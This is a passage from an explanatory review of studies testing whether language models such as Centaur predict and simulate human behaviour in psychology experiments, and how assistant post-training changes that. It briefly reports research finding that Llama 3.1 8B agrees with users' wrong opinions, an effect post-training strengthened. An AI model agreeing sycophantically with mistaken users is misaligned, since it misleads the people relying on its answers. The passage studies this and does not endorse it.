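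Lehmen and colleagues then removed the code, the task description, or the person's earlier tasks and responses. If Centaur's advantage over Llama depended mainly on earlier responses, removing them should have reduced that advantage.

| Input | Size of Centaur's advantage over Llama (d) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.17 |
| Without the code | 0.13 |
| Without the task description | 0.13 |
| Without earlier tasks and responses | 0.43 |

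Instead, the advantage more than doubled. Lehmen and colleagues conclude that Centaur makes better use of the task than Llama does and relies less on patterns in past responses. This is evidence against the idea that training on human choices taught Centaur only to continue sequences.

Familiarity with the response format may explain part of the result. Participants in most of the studies answered with a single character, as in many of the Psych-101 experiments. Centaur already favoured such answers, while Llama could learn the format from earlier responses, so Llama would lose more without those responses even if neither model understood the code. Lehmen and colleagues offer this explanation for Centaur's large advantage when the input contained no information, and they count familiarity with the format as one of the two main sources of its improvement. Centaur's loss of advantage without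 the code or the description is better evidence that it used information about the task, but the loss is small.

Centaur also gained less than Llama from the code in the three studies of "atoms of confusion", small patterns in code that often mislead readers. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that these patterns involve mental processes that the training data represent poorly. If so, Centaur's advantage is weakest where human readers make characteristic mistakes. The study also had no cognitive model of code reading to compare with Centaur, so it does not directly test Xie and Zhu's claim about Centaur's lead over psychological theories.

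### Predicting a player and playing alone

A rule that always repeats the last choice can predict a person's choices very well and still play badly itself. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the two swap after round 50. A person starts on the better machine, notices after the swap that it pays less often, and changes to the other machine in round 56, which is their only switch in 100 rounds.

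Now a simple rule gives a probability of 0.95 to the person repeating the previous choice. It makes 99 predictions, starting with round 2. It is right 98 times, at a cost of −ln 0.95 = 0.05 each, and wrong once, at a cost of −ln 0.05 = 3.00:

average error = (98 × 0.051 + 1 × 3.00) / 99 ≈ 0.08

Guessing would give an error of 0.69, so the rule looks like a very good model of this person. When the rule is used to make choices on its own, it starts on a random machine and switches about once every 20 rounds, regardless of what the machines pay. On average, it would get 50 payouts in 100 rounds, compared with 77 for the person. The predictive score doesn't reflect this difference because the rule makes a serious mistake only in the one round where the person shows what they have learned.

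Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use such a rule to explain why they tested Centaur in both ways. The program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and chemists can use its predictions even though it does not model how proteins fold. Binz and colleagues had proposed using Centaur similarly, to try out experiments before recruiting people. Namazova and colleagues accept that such a simulator would not need human mechanisms, but it would have to behave like a participant when no participant's choices are available.

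Their first task was the game with the swapped machines. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some of its 32 runs it settled on one machine and never switched, and in others it appeared to switch at random. Llama adapted more clearly when it played alone.

In this task, the models had to predict synthetic choices. Namazova and colleagues generated them with a Rescorla–Wagner model, the standard learning rule that Binz and colleagues had compared with Centaur. The predictive result therefore shows how well Centaur predicts the rule's choices, and the curve it failed to match also came from that rule. The failure still counts against Centaur as a simulator, because real people also change machines a few rounds after a swap. But the experiment cannot show how far Centaur's behaviour was from that of people in this game.

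The second task, the horizon task, used human data. People who have six choices instead of one try the less certain machine more often at first, and choose the better machine more often as the game goes on. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as the Rescorla–Wagner model did. When Centaur played on its own, having more choices did not make it try the less certain machine more often at first, and it did not improve as much as people did over the game.

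This conflicts with the published results, in which Centaur earned about as many points as people and explored to a similar degree. The scores are easy to reconcile, because a player can match people's average without improving. If people chose the better machine 60%, 70%, 75%, 80%, 82% and 83% of the time over six rounds, a player who chose it 75% of the time in every round would have the same average and earn roughly the same points. The results on exploration are harder to reconcile. Binz and colleagues measured directly how often Centaur tried the less familiar machine, whereas Namazova and colleagues plotted how often the model chose the better machine, using 31 simulated players. Running both analyses on the same simulated games would show whether the measures or the simulations caused the disagreement.

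The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. A player has to match cards by colour, shape or number without being told which, and the correct rule changes from time to time. The only feedback is "REPEAT" or "SWITCH". People sometimes stick to the old rule after a change (a perseveration error) or abandon a rule that still works (a set-loss error). Centaur made many more errors of both kinds than people did. A cognitive model with four parameters came closer to human behaviour and predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

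The predictive comparison gave the cognitive model an advantage, because the researchers had fitted it to other participants in the same test and Centaur had no training on card sorting. Centaur's result when it played alone is more damaging, because the prompt explained the three possible rules and the feedback well enough for an adult to play. Its extra errors suggest that it did not reliably keep track of the current rule, even though it had learned from many other tasks in which people adjust to feedback.

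Namazova and colleagues thank Binz for feedback on how to use and evaluate Centaur, so they are less likely to have made a simple mistake in running the model. Their results weaken the claim that Centaur can stand in for human participants, but do not contradict its predictive scores, which the researchers call a significant step.

### Models without the special training

If Centaur predicts people well because it shares something with human minds, models without its training on human choices should do worse. Da Pelo and colleagues tested five newer language models, without fine-tuning them, on the spaceship-and-alien version of the two-step task. They gave each model a file with information about the task's reward structure, and software searched the file for relevant passages before every answer. The table compares these models' scores with those that Binz and colleagues published for the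 magic-carpet version.

| Model | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with task file | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, with task file | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.1, with task file | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with task file | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with task file | 0.58 |
| Cognitive model | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.63 |

The difference between Centaur's and Llama 4 Maverick's scores was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.095). Da Pelo and colleagues argue that if ordinary models can come this close, Centaur's score is no reason to attribute human-like mechanisms to it.

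The comparison has serious weaknesses, some of which Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge. Centaur's score comes from the probabilities it assigns to each key. The researchers had each of the other models make each of 300 decisions 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the person's. They set the temperature to zero, which should produce the same answer every time, so any variation came mainly from instabilities in the software. These frequencies may differ greatly from the models' own probabilities. The significance tests are also approximate, because the researchers had to estimate the spread of Centaur's errors from a published confidence interval.

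In a control experiment, the researchers removed information about the current round's reward from the file. The error rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, almost as high as for guessing, so the models' good scores had depended heavily on that information. If the file revealed the current round's reward, the models had information that participants lack when they choose. A low error on this task can therefore come from sources other than a human-like process, but the experiment is poor evidence that untuned models match Centaur under equal conditions.

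### Prediction and explanation

Da Pelo and colleagues use their results to warn against what they call the ascription fallacy. The fallacy is to treat human-level performance as proof of human-like mechanisms, and then explain the machine's answers with the theory that explains people's. For example, psychologists say that people switch ships after a rare route because they plan ahead. If Centaur also switches, it would be a fallacy to conclude from that alone that it plans as people do.

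They extend the warning to Centaur's other successes. The model's uncertainty predicted how long people took to respond, but that uncertainty is calculated entirely from its choice probabilities. A model that predicts choices well should therefore also predict response times well, whatever process it uses. Similarly, the model's internal activity could predict brain activity because both reflect the same instructions, outcomes and key presses.

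The fallacy is to treat matching behaviour as sufficient to show a shared mechanism. Palminteri and Wu's argument still allows behaviour to count as evidence of a mechanism when it would be unlikely under rival explanations. Centaur's predictive scores are weak evidence by this standard because its developers trained it to predict human behaviour. Its results on new tasks are stronger evidence, but they are mixed. Centaur showed a small gain on computer code and clearly failed at card sorting.

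Da Pelo and colleagues also propose a way to score mechanisms separately from performance. They list four features that they think a human-like player of the two-step task needs, and credit Centaur with only one, keeping information available between the first choice and the outcome. In their view, it lacks a human limit on memory, an explicit calculation from the routes, and learning that updates the model after each round. They give it 0.96 out of 1 for matching human performance but only 0.17 for structure.

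These structural scores depend on judgements about the model's design. Centaur gets no credit for learning because its weights stay fixed while it plays. But its internal activity changes as results accumulate in its input, and that activity might encode something like a running estimate of each ship's value. Da Pelo and colleagues did not examine the model's internal activity to check whether it does.

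In a 2025 commentary, Orr and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, and Centaur proposes none. They therefore describe it as a step towards a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition". They also point out that people and Centaur did not do the same experiments. In the go/no-go task, for example, 463 people responded to stimuli on a screen, while Centaur received a written account of what happened. Nobody had tested whether people behaved the same way when given the written version, so a match between Centaur and the participants might depend on information that the translation into text added or removed.

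A follow-up paper, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), disputes that Centaur performs many different tasks. Orr, Cranford and colleagues imagine a demon, named after Zenon Pylyshyn, that can compare any two experiments perfectly. It lists the instructions, the goals and the exact procedure that the person or model uses in each. For Centaur, the procedure is always to read the text so far and produce the next token, so the demon would judge the two experiments identical in all 12,720 possible pairs of the 160 experiments. On this view, Centaur takes part in none of them and only completes stories about people who did.

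The story description fits the odd results with digits and the letter J, but the argument about generality depends on how broadly one describes the procedure. A person's brain also does one thing in every experiment if the description is "turn signals from the senses into movements". Centaur might track payouts in a slot-machine story and compare features in a story about choosing products, which would be different procedures when described in more detail. Pylyshyn's strong equivalence requires a comparison at that level of detail, and "predicting the next token" is too general a description for that comparison.

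Centaur's supporters can accept most of these objections and still consider the model useful. Binz and colleagues used it to find what existing theories of product choice had missed, and that use did not require Centaur to share a mechanism with the participants.

Peters mentions that Centaur can also be used to estimate how much of people's behaviour any theory could predict. In the original two-step task, guessing has an error of 0.69, the cognitive model 0.60 and Centaur 0.50. The cognitive model therefore reduces the error by 0.09, which is less than half of the possible reduction of at least 0.19. Without Centaur, psychologists might have assumed that the cognitive model's remaining error was mostly random.

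Xie and Zhu's findings affect how psychologists should respond when Centaur predicts choices better than their theory does. If its advantage comes mainly from people repeating their earlier choices, adding a stronger habit of repetition to the theory may close the gap without improving the theory's account of planning. Researchers can check this by adding the habit, fitting the theory to each person and examining the choices that Centaur still predicts better, which are the most likely to reveal a missing part of the theory.

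Binz has also made a stronger claim, telling The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must have learned "things that are important for human cognition". He inferred this from games where players had to anticipate an opponent, in which Centaur, like people, predicted human players better than artificial ones. But Centaur was trained on millions of human choices and no artificial ones, which would make human players easier to predict whatever process the model used. The result supports Binz if "things" means regularities in how people behave, but it is little evidence about whether Centaur produces its predictions by the processes that create those regularities in people.

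Bowers compares Centaur and the human mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which show the same time but work differently. He argues that the main aim of cognitive science is to explain how the mind works, and that accurate prediction does not do this. The digital clock could still show that a theory of the analogue clock predicts a time five minutes slow, but someone would have to open the analogue clock to find the mistake in the theory.

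## Why base models predict people better than assistants do

Training on human choices made Centaur better than its base model at predicting what people do in experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that the post-training that turns base models into assistants makes them worse at this.

### A test on 208,000 people

The team, which includes several of Centaur's developers, asked researchers on social media for transcripts of their experiments. The resulting dataset, Psych-201, contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people, about 3.5 times as many people as Psych-101. It also covers more types of experiment and a wider range of ages and nationalities.

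A good model of people has to predict their mistakes. In one experiment, participants judge whether compound words exist in English. The person in a sample transcript correctly rejects "bunkpunk" and accepts "bloodshed", but wrongly rejects "seaplane". A model that gives the correct answer for "seaplane" a probability of 0.99 has an error (negative log-likelihood) of 4.61 on that response, while a model that gives it a probability of 0.90 has an error of 2.30.

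Binz and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions in three families: Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3 and the fully open Olmo 3. For each experiment, they expressed the difference in negative log-likelihood as Cohen's d, then averaged these values across experiments. They also compared four generations of Qwen. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reported the figures for each type of experiment from a chart in the paper.

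| Comparison | Category | Base model's lead (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of post-training | Following instructions | 0.11 |
| | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.14 |
| | Handling images | 0.07 |
| Type of experiment | Economic games | 0.06 |
| | Reasoning | 0.12 |
| | Psycholinguistics | 0.18 |
| Generation, instruction-trained | Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| | Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| | Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

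These differences are small, since even a d of 0.2 conventionally counts as a small effect, but the base model is ahead in almost every direct comparison. Each generation of Qwen base models predicted people better than the last, and post-training worsened the newer models' predictions more.

Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language experiments because they are models of human language. In reasoning experiments, people rely on rules of thumb, which post-training may replace with correct solutions in models. The human-like errors that vanished in ChatGPT fit this explanation. However, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found no evidence that reasoning models were less biased than comparable models that answered directly. Both kinds of model mostly erred in the opposite direction from people.

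*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) found a similar trend in OpenAI's models. GPT-5's evaluations of games were closer to game theory than o3's, but further from human judgments. Until then, models that reasoned had been closer to both than models that answered without reasoning.

### More than overconfidence

Post-trained models often give one answer a very high probability, as davinci-003 did in opinion surveys. If 60% of people choose option A and 40% choose B, a model that gives A a probability of 0.6 has an average log loss of 0.67, while one that gives it 0.95 has an average log loss of 1.23. Both models favour A, so both correctly predict 60% of the choices.

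Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models were also less accurate in experiments with a fixed set of options. Greater confidence alone should not lower accuracy, so post-training also changed which answers the models favoured. Overconfidence may still cause part of the gap. The prompt format does not explain the gap, because the post-trained models did even worse in the chat format designed for them.

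The team also tested whether persona prompting improves predictions of individuals. Before each transcript, they added a short interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where available. This had almost no effect (d between −0.02 and 0.02), and the effect was no larger in studies of development, where age is known to matter.

The models' input also included each person's earlier responses, which may explain why the descriptions added so little. Simulated survey respondents have no earlier responses, so descriptions may still help estimate a group's average answer.

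### Games with a history

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on how well they predict 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. People divided a sum of money, decided whether to buy from a seller who might be lying, negotiated a price, or played one of two classic games ten times. Their opponents were language models or strategies derived from one, though the participants did not know this for certain.

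The researchers gave each model the rules and the game so far, then correlated its probabilities with people's decisions. They counted the model with the higher correlation as the better predictor.

| Game | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated classic games | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 213 | 22 |

This ratio of nearly ten to one excludes pairs in which both models predicted poorly or either one often favoured text that was not a valid decision. Without these exclusions, base models won 380 comparisons to 100, or nearly four to one.

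Some of the differences were large. In bargaining, predictions from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, from which Centaur was built, correlated with human decisions at 0.39. The post-trained version's predictions correlated at −0.27, so it tended to give acceptance a higher probability where people refused. Base models still predicted better when the models were told to predict what a participant had decided.

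The result reversed when there was no history. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on games played once and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. They also won 61 of 93 comparisons on the first round of bargaining, but only 4 of 86 on later rounds.

### When people follow the textbook

Two games show why history could matter. In both, two players choose A or B at the same time. The payoffs below are invented and show what you would earn. The other player faces the same rules.

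| You | Other player | Harmony game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 4 | 3 |
| A | B | 3 | 1 |
| B | A | 2 | 4 |
| B | B | 1 | 2 |

In the harmony game, option A pays you more whatever the other player does, so it is the game-theoretic solution and people have little reason to choose anything else. A model that predicts the textbook solution will therefore predict people's choices well. Post-trained models won 59 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games of this type.

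In the prisoner's dilemma, you earn more by choosing B whatever the other player does, but you both earn more if you both choose A than if you both choose B. If the players know the game lasts ten rounds, the textbook solution is to choose B every time. Neither has a reason to cooperate by choosing A in the last round, because no later round can reward it. That removes the reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and so on back to the first.

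In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, people often cooperate while the other player does and retaliate when betrayed. Suppose a woman cooperates for four rounds, is betrayed, and then defects until her opponent cooperates again. A model will get some of her choices wrong if it always predicts defection, the textbook choice, or always predicts cooperation, the considerate one. To predict both her cooperation and her retaliation, it has to use what happened in earlier rounds. In rounds 4 to 7, base models won 93 comparisons against assistants and lost 23.

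Shapira and colleagues call post-trained models "normative", but they use the word for both game-theoretic solutions and conduct that raters approve of. In the prisoner's dilemma, these can be opposite choices. Their clearest evidence is for the game-theoretic sense. In one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions correlated with the textbook solution at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for base models.

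The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence that base models lead in repeated games. The paper's appendix reports near-zero correlations between human choices in one-shot games and the predictions of both kinds of model, which is hard to reconcile with the reported results. The base model predicted lottery choices better in 21 of the 32 Qwen pairs. Post-trained models' lead in first rounds was statistically significant only in bargaining.

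Base models might also do better in later rounds because they are better at continuing a pattern, as a rule that predicts "same as last time" does. Shapira and colleagues tried a prompt without the dialogue history, but too few pairs gave usable answers.

Psych-201 includes both one-shot and repeated games, so opposite effects may partly cancel out. This could explain why the gap is so small for its economic games.

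### What the training target changes

Models became less human-like when developers rewarded good answers and more human-like when developers trained them on human choices. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's training improved its predictions even on Psych-201 experiments it had not seen (d = 0.28). Imitation explains these changes more easily than a fixed human-like mechanism does, because training determines what a model imitates. If a fixed mechanism produced the match with human behavior, the match should persist when the training goal changes.

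*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) also argues that models show biases when choosing between gambles because they imitate behaviour described in their training text. It suggests that scientific reports of human biases may strengthen the same biases in models.

Post-training often uses text written by other models, which could by itself make a model less human-like. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, removed this possibility by using only online answers that people had written and voted on. In a standard form of preference training, the ideal result is

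new probability = old probability × exp(r / β) / Z

where r is how much raters like an answer, β limits how far the model may move, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 80% of people answer a question briefly and 20% thoroughly, and a model matches these shares. Raters prefer thorough answers, so exp(r / β) is 4 for a thorough answer and 1 for a brief one. Multiplying each share by this factor gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for thorough answers and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for brief ones, so the trained model gives each type half the time. Its average error in predicting people's answers rises from 0.50 to 0.69. If raters preferred brief answers by the same factor, the error would also rise, to 0.62.

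Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models. The more unevenly they weighted human answers, the less well the models predicted unseen ones, whether the extra weight went to popular or unpopular answers. Random weights worsened predictions at least as much. Preference training could make a model more human-like if raters' preferences happened to correct its errors, but the researchers found no consistent evidence of this in three datasets.

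### People change with training too

A model could have a human-like mechanism and then learn to answer differently, as people can. Someone who takes a logic course may stop falling for the Linda problem, and someone paid for correct answers may check them more carefully. Neither change would show that their earlier mistakes were imitation.

This objection shows that a change in behaviour is not enough to identify what caused the earlier behaviour. But it does not easily explain where the changes occur. The largest gap in Psych-201 is in psycholinguistics, which includes tasks such as judging whether a word exists. A course in giving helpful advice would probably not change how a person makes that judgement. Experience did change how people played in Shapira's study, but the base models predicted their later choices better than the assistants did.

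Researchers could test this objection directly by paying people for correct answers, or by asking them to answer as a conscientious adviser would. The objection would be much stronger if this changed people's answers to the same questions as post-training does for a base model, and by similar amounts.

A process inside a model can also survive post-training while its influence on the answers changes. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied why Llama 3.1 8B agrees with wrong opinions stated by the user. The components responsible already existed in the base model, and post-training more than doubled the average effect of the strongest early ones. The loss of human-likeness is therefore evidence against the idea that a fixed mechanism controls a model's answers, but a base model could still imitate people partly by using steps similar to theirs.

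### Assistants that can describe people

Some studies have found that assistants predict people better than base models do. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the way groups of people answered questions from 20 datasets. A score of 0 means a model did no better than predicting an even split between the options, and 100 is a perfect prediction. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 13, and the post-trained version scored 28. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 41.

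The researchers judged base models by the probability they assigned to each option. They asked post-trained models to state percentages instead, such as 30% for A and 70% for B, because these models did much worse when judged by their probabilities. An assistant can therefore describe how a group would answer without answering like its members. Even so, Hu and colleagues found that post-training improved predictions only where people largely agreed, and made them worse where opinion was divided.

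*BehaviorBench* (2026) likewise found that leading commercial models were best at predicting individuals, while models trained on behavioural data did well at matching the spread of answers in a group.

Older studies even found that human feedback made models more human-like. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen) tested three versions of GPT-3 on language tasks, and *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with other experiments. Perhaps early base models struggled to follow the tasks at all, so post-training did more good than harm. The very small gap for Qwen2 also suggests that earlier post-training affected human-likeness less.

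### Should assistants stay human-like?

Binz and colleagues want post-training methods that preserve base models' ability to predict people. They suggest using such models to simulate patients for trainee psychiatrists, plan school curricula and forecast responses to new policies. Ordinary advice also depends on predicting people. An assistant that expects everyone to act sensibly might tell a manager that staff will accept a pay cut to keep their jobs, even though many would resign in anger.

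Human-like choices could also help developers predict assistants from findings in psychology, though less reliably if the likeness comes only from imitation.

One argument against making assistants more human-like is that users usually want better answers than a typical person would give. For example, an assistant negotiating for a customer should not imitate a person who rejects a good offer out of spite. Yuan and colleagues also warn that more human-like models could make it easier to impersonate people, manipulate them, and trick them into giving up information or access.

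Developers could avoid this conflict by building separate models for research. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) presents one called Chiron, trained on personal writing, questionnaires and experiments. Training such models can take little compute. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned 14 base models on Psych-101, each in 3 to 49 hours on a single graphics processor. However, companies do not release the base versions of many leading assistants, so outside researchers cannot build on them.

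A single model could also answer as an assistant by default and predict people on request. Asking for percentages already achieves some of this. In Yuan's experiments, persona prompting made models' average style more human but recovered less of the variation between people. Training directly on human answers recovered both. A developer who did this would have to stop the model from giving ordinary users the brief or incomplete answers that people often write.

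## Comparing how people and models carry out the same task

Psychologists infer how people do a task from process measures, such as the order of clicks or the reaction to a mistake. In memory tests, for example, people recall less of a list as it gets longer, remember the first and last items best, and sometimes swap neighbouring ones. These patterns suggest a limited memory that keeps track of order imperfectly. A system that copied its input would show none of them, so Centaur's perfect recall of very long digit lists counted against the idea that it shares a memory mechanism with people. People also tend to respond more slowly after a mistake, which suggests that they noticed it and became more careful.

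The order in which people search for information can reveal their strategy. In a Mouselab task, participants explore a map of possible rewards with the mouse before they move, so the computer records what they considered and when. Eye movements provide similar evidence. *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests* reports that people with higher reasoning ability spent a larger share of their time on the puzzle and looked at the answer options later. They probably worked out the answer first and then looked for it among the options.

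Psychologists need such measures because people can also get the right answer in an unexpected way. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* warns that people who do well on a test of language understanding may not have used the reasoning the test is meant to measure.

### One task and its process measures

In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player repeatedly takes a card from one of four decks and wins or loses money. Decks A and B are risky, while C and D are safer and better in the long run. These two ten-round games are invented.

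| | Choices | Good decks | Learning slope | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | A B A B C D C C D C | 6 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Player 2 | A A C C C D D D B B | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.67 |

The learning slope is the share of choices from good decks in the second half of the game minus the share in the first half. For Player 1, this is 5/5 − 1/5 = 0.8. Stickiness is how often a player repeats the previous choice, which Player 1 did on one of nine opportunities and Player 2 did on six. Both players chose good decks equally often, but only Player 1 appears to have learned which decks were good. Psychologists also measure how often a player stays with a deck after a win, how often they leave it after a loss, and how evenly they use all four decks.

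### Level scores and different play

In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared people and models on 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology. They used data from 97 people and 150 model runs of the whole set, 50 each by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each step, the model received a screenshot and replied with an action, which software turned into a click or key press.

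On 13 of the tasks, the models' scores did not differ significantly from people's, and the median difference was very small (d = 0.08). For example, people and models were equally good at the picture tests websites use to keep out bots, in which the user clicks every tile that shows a certain object. But they clicked the tiles in different orders.

The researchers then trained a classifier for each task to estimate the probability that a run came from a person, using the process measures. They tested each classifier on runs it had not seen and scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen human run higher than a randomly chosen model run. Suppose a classifier rates three human runs 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three model runs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The human run has the higher rating in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing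 would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

| Information given to the classifier | 13 tasks with level scores | 17 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Process measures | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Score alone | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The researchers chose those 13 tasks because people and models scored similarly on them, so the classifier's 0.55 from scores alone is unsurprising. Its 0.88 from process measures is more important, because it means that people and models with similar scores usually behaved differently in other ways. However, the comparison somewhat favours process measures, since the classifier received only one score per task but usually several process measures. Some of these measures were also scores for part of a task, such as accuracy on the easier and harder items.

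Rmus and colleagues also compared the assistants with Centaur on three tasks they could present as text: the Iowa Gambling Task, card sorting with changing rules, and information sampling, in which a player turns over number tiles before deciding which of two rows has the higher values. The table shows the average size of the difference from people across the process measures, in Cohen's d.

| | Information sampling | Iowa gambling | Card sorting | Average |
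|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.56 | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 3.32 | 0.48 | 1.65 |

Centaur was closest to people on average, but Claude was closer on card sorting, a game Centaur had also played badly in an earlier study. A Qwen2.5 assistant with only 1.5 billion parameters averaged 0.86, closer to people than the three much more capable assistants. Further training on human data generally narrowed the gap between models and people, but the improvement carried over poorly to other tasks.

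### What the differences could mean

Some of the differences may come from how the researchers presented the tasks. In the visual memory task, people briefly saw coloured squares, then had to click where one of them had been. The sample prompt for the models includes the original picture with the question, so a model did not need to remember anything. In the information sampling task, the instructions for people included a points penalty for each tile they turned over, but the sample prompt for the models does not mention one. A model that turned over more tiles than people did might only have been following different instructions.

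The models also saw separate screenshots, while people saw continuous movement. Rmus and colleagues think this difference explains many of the models' low scores, and it could have affected the process measures too. All three assistants date from 2025, and newer models have since succeeded them. Three of the four researchers list an affiliation with Proof of Human, a company that works on telling people from machines, so they have a commercial interest in finding measures that do this.

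A more basic limitation is that process measures are themselves behaviour, so a model could learn from examples to slow down after mistakes without noticing them, just as it can learn to give the usual answer to a puzzle. A mismatch is not conclusive either, because the same mechanism can produce different behaviour. Two people might both update their estimates of each deck with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but a classifier could tell their games apart if one had a higher learning rate and therefore switched decks more often. As with other behaviour, a match is most informative when rival theories do not predict it.

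### Thinking time and the length of a model's working

The length of a model's written working is evidence of a similarity between models and people. Reasoning models are language models trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in writing before they answer. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of tokens in this working with the time people took on the same problems. The study counted tokens rather than seconds because a model's speed depends on the computer it runs on.

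The PNAS version of the study used seven kinds of problem. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens. Visual puzzles were the most demanding for both people and models. In these puzzles, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. The developers of reasoning models had not tried to make them resemble people in this respect.

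Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the token counts of one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, had an average correlation of 0.57 with people's response times within each kind of problem, and 0.97 across the averages for the seven kinds. The 0.97 is based on only seven points, ranging from simple sums to grid puzzles, and such a wide range can produce a high correlation, as it did with moral ratings. The 0.57 is more informative because it comes from comparing problems of the same kind.

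Problem length alone could produce such a correlation, because longer problems take people longer to read and give a model more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this with problems about choosing the best explanation for something. People took longer over longer problems (r = 0.67), but even after the researchers controlled for length, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote more on the problems that took people more time. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used made-up words, found the correlation for OpenAI's o4-mini but not for reasoning models in general.

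These results are stronger evidence of similarity than Centaur's ability to predict response times, because these models were not specially trained on people's choices. The kind of similarity is still in question.

### Does shared difficulty imply shared steps?

Two librarians can put books in alphabetical order in different ways. The first takes one book at a time and compares it with the books she has already sorted, starting from the end of the row, until she finds its place. The second divides the books into smaller and smaller groups, then merges the groups in order. The table shows the approximate average number of comparisons each librarian needs if the books start in random order, and the number each needs if they start in alphabetical order.

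| Books | One at a time | Merging groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10, random order | 30 | 23 |
| 20, random order | 111 | 64 |
| 40, random order | 426 | 165 |
| 40, already in order | 39 | 100 |

Across the first three rows, the correlation between the librarians' efforts is above 0.99 even though they follow different steps, because more books mean more work with either method. To tell the methods apart, an observer needs a case like the last row, where one method saves much more work than the other. People's thinking times and a model's token counts could likewise correlate highly because some problems take more work with either method. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) makes this point about its own results on content moderation, noting that systems that differ internally can still distribute effort similarly if each adapts to the task.

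Hu and Wang report that de Varda and colleagues, replying to a critic, claimed only a match between the demands of problems and the effort spent on them, not between algorithms. Reinforcement learning could produce such a match without the model imitating human thinking times. A model is more likely to solve a problem that requires many intermediate results if it writes them down, so training rewards it for doing so. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that the model writes more for complex tasks, though it still sometimes writes too much for simple ones.

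Some critics doubt that the token counts measure effort. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed it completely. Accuracy hardly changed on five of them. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, although people took longer to add two-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to write more about hard problems because their training data paired such problems with longer solutions.

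Hu and Wang's results make this explanation less likely. They tested gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version on four changes that make arithmetic harder, such as adding a third number or requiring a carry. Across three effort settings, the models produced more tokens on the harder problems in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people significantly when the sums appeared in digits but not when they appeared in words, and the larger model's token counts followed the same pattern. A general habit of writing more about hard problems would not obviously explain this difference. Hu and Wang also cite earlier work in which smaller models learned from a reasoning model's written solutions. The average correlation with people's response times fell from 0.64 for the original models to 0.34 for the smaller ones. If copying long solutions were enough to match people's response times, the correlation should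 have fallen less.

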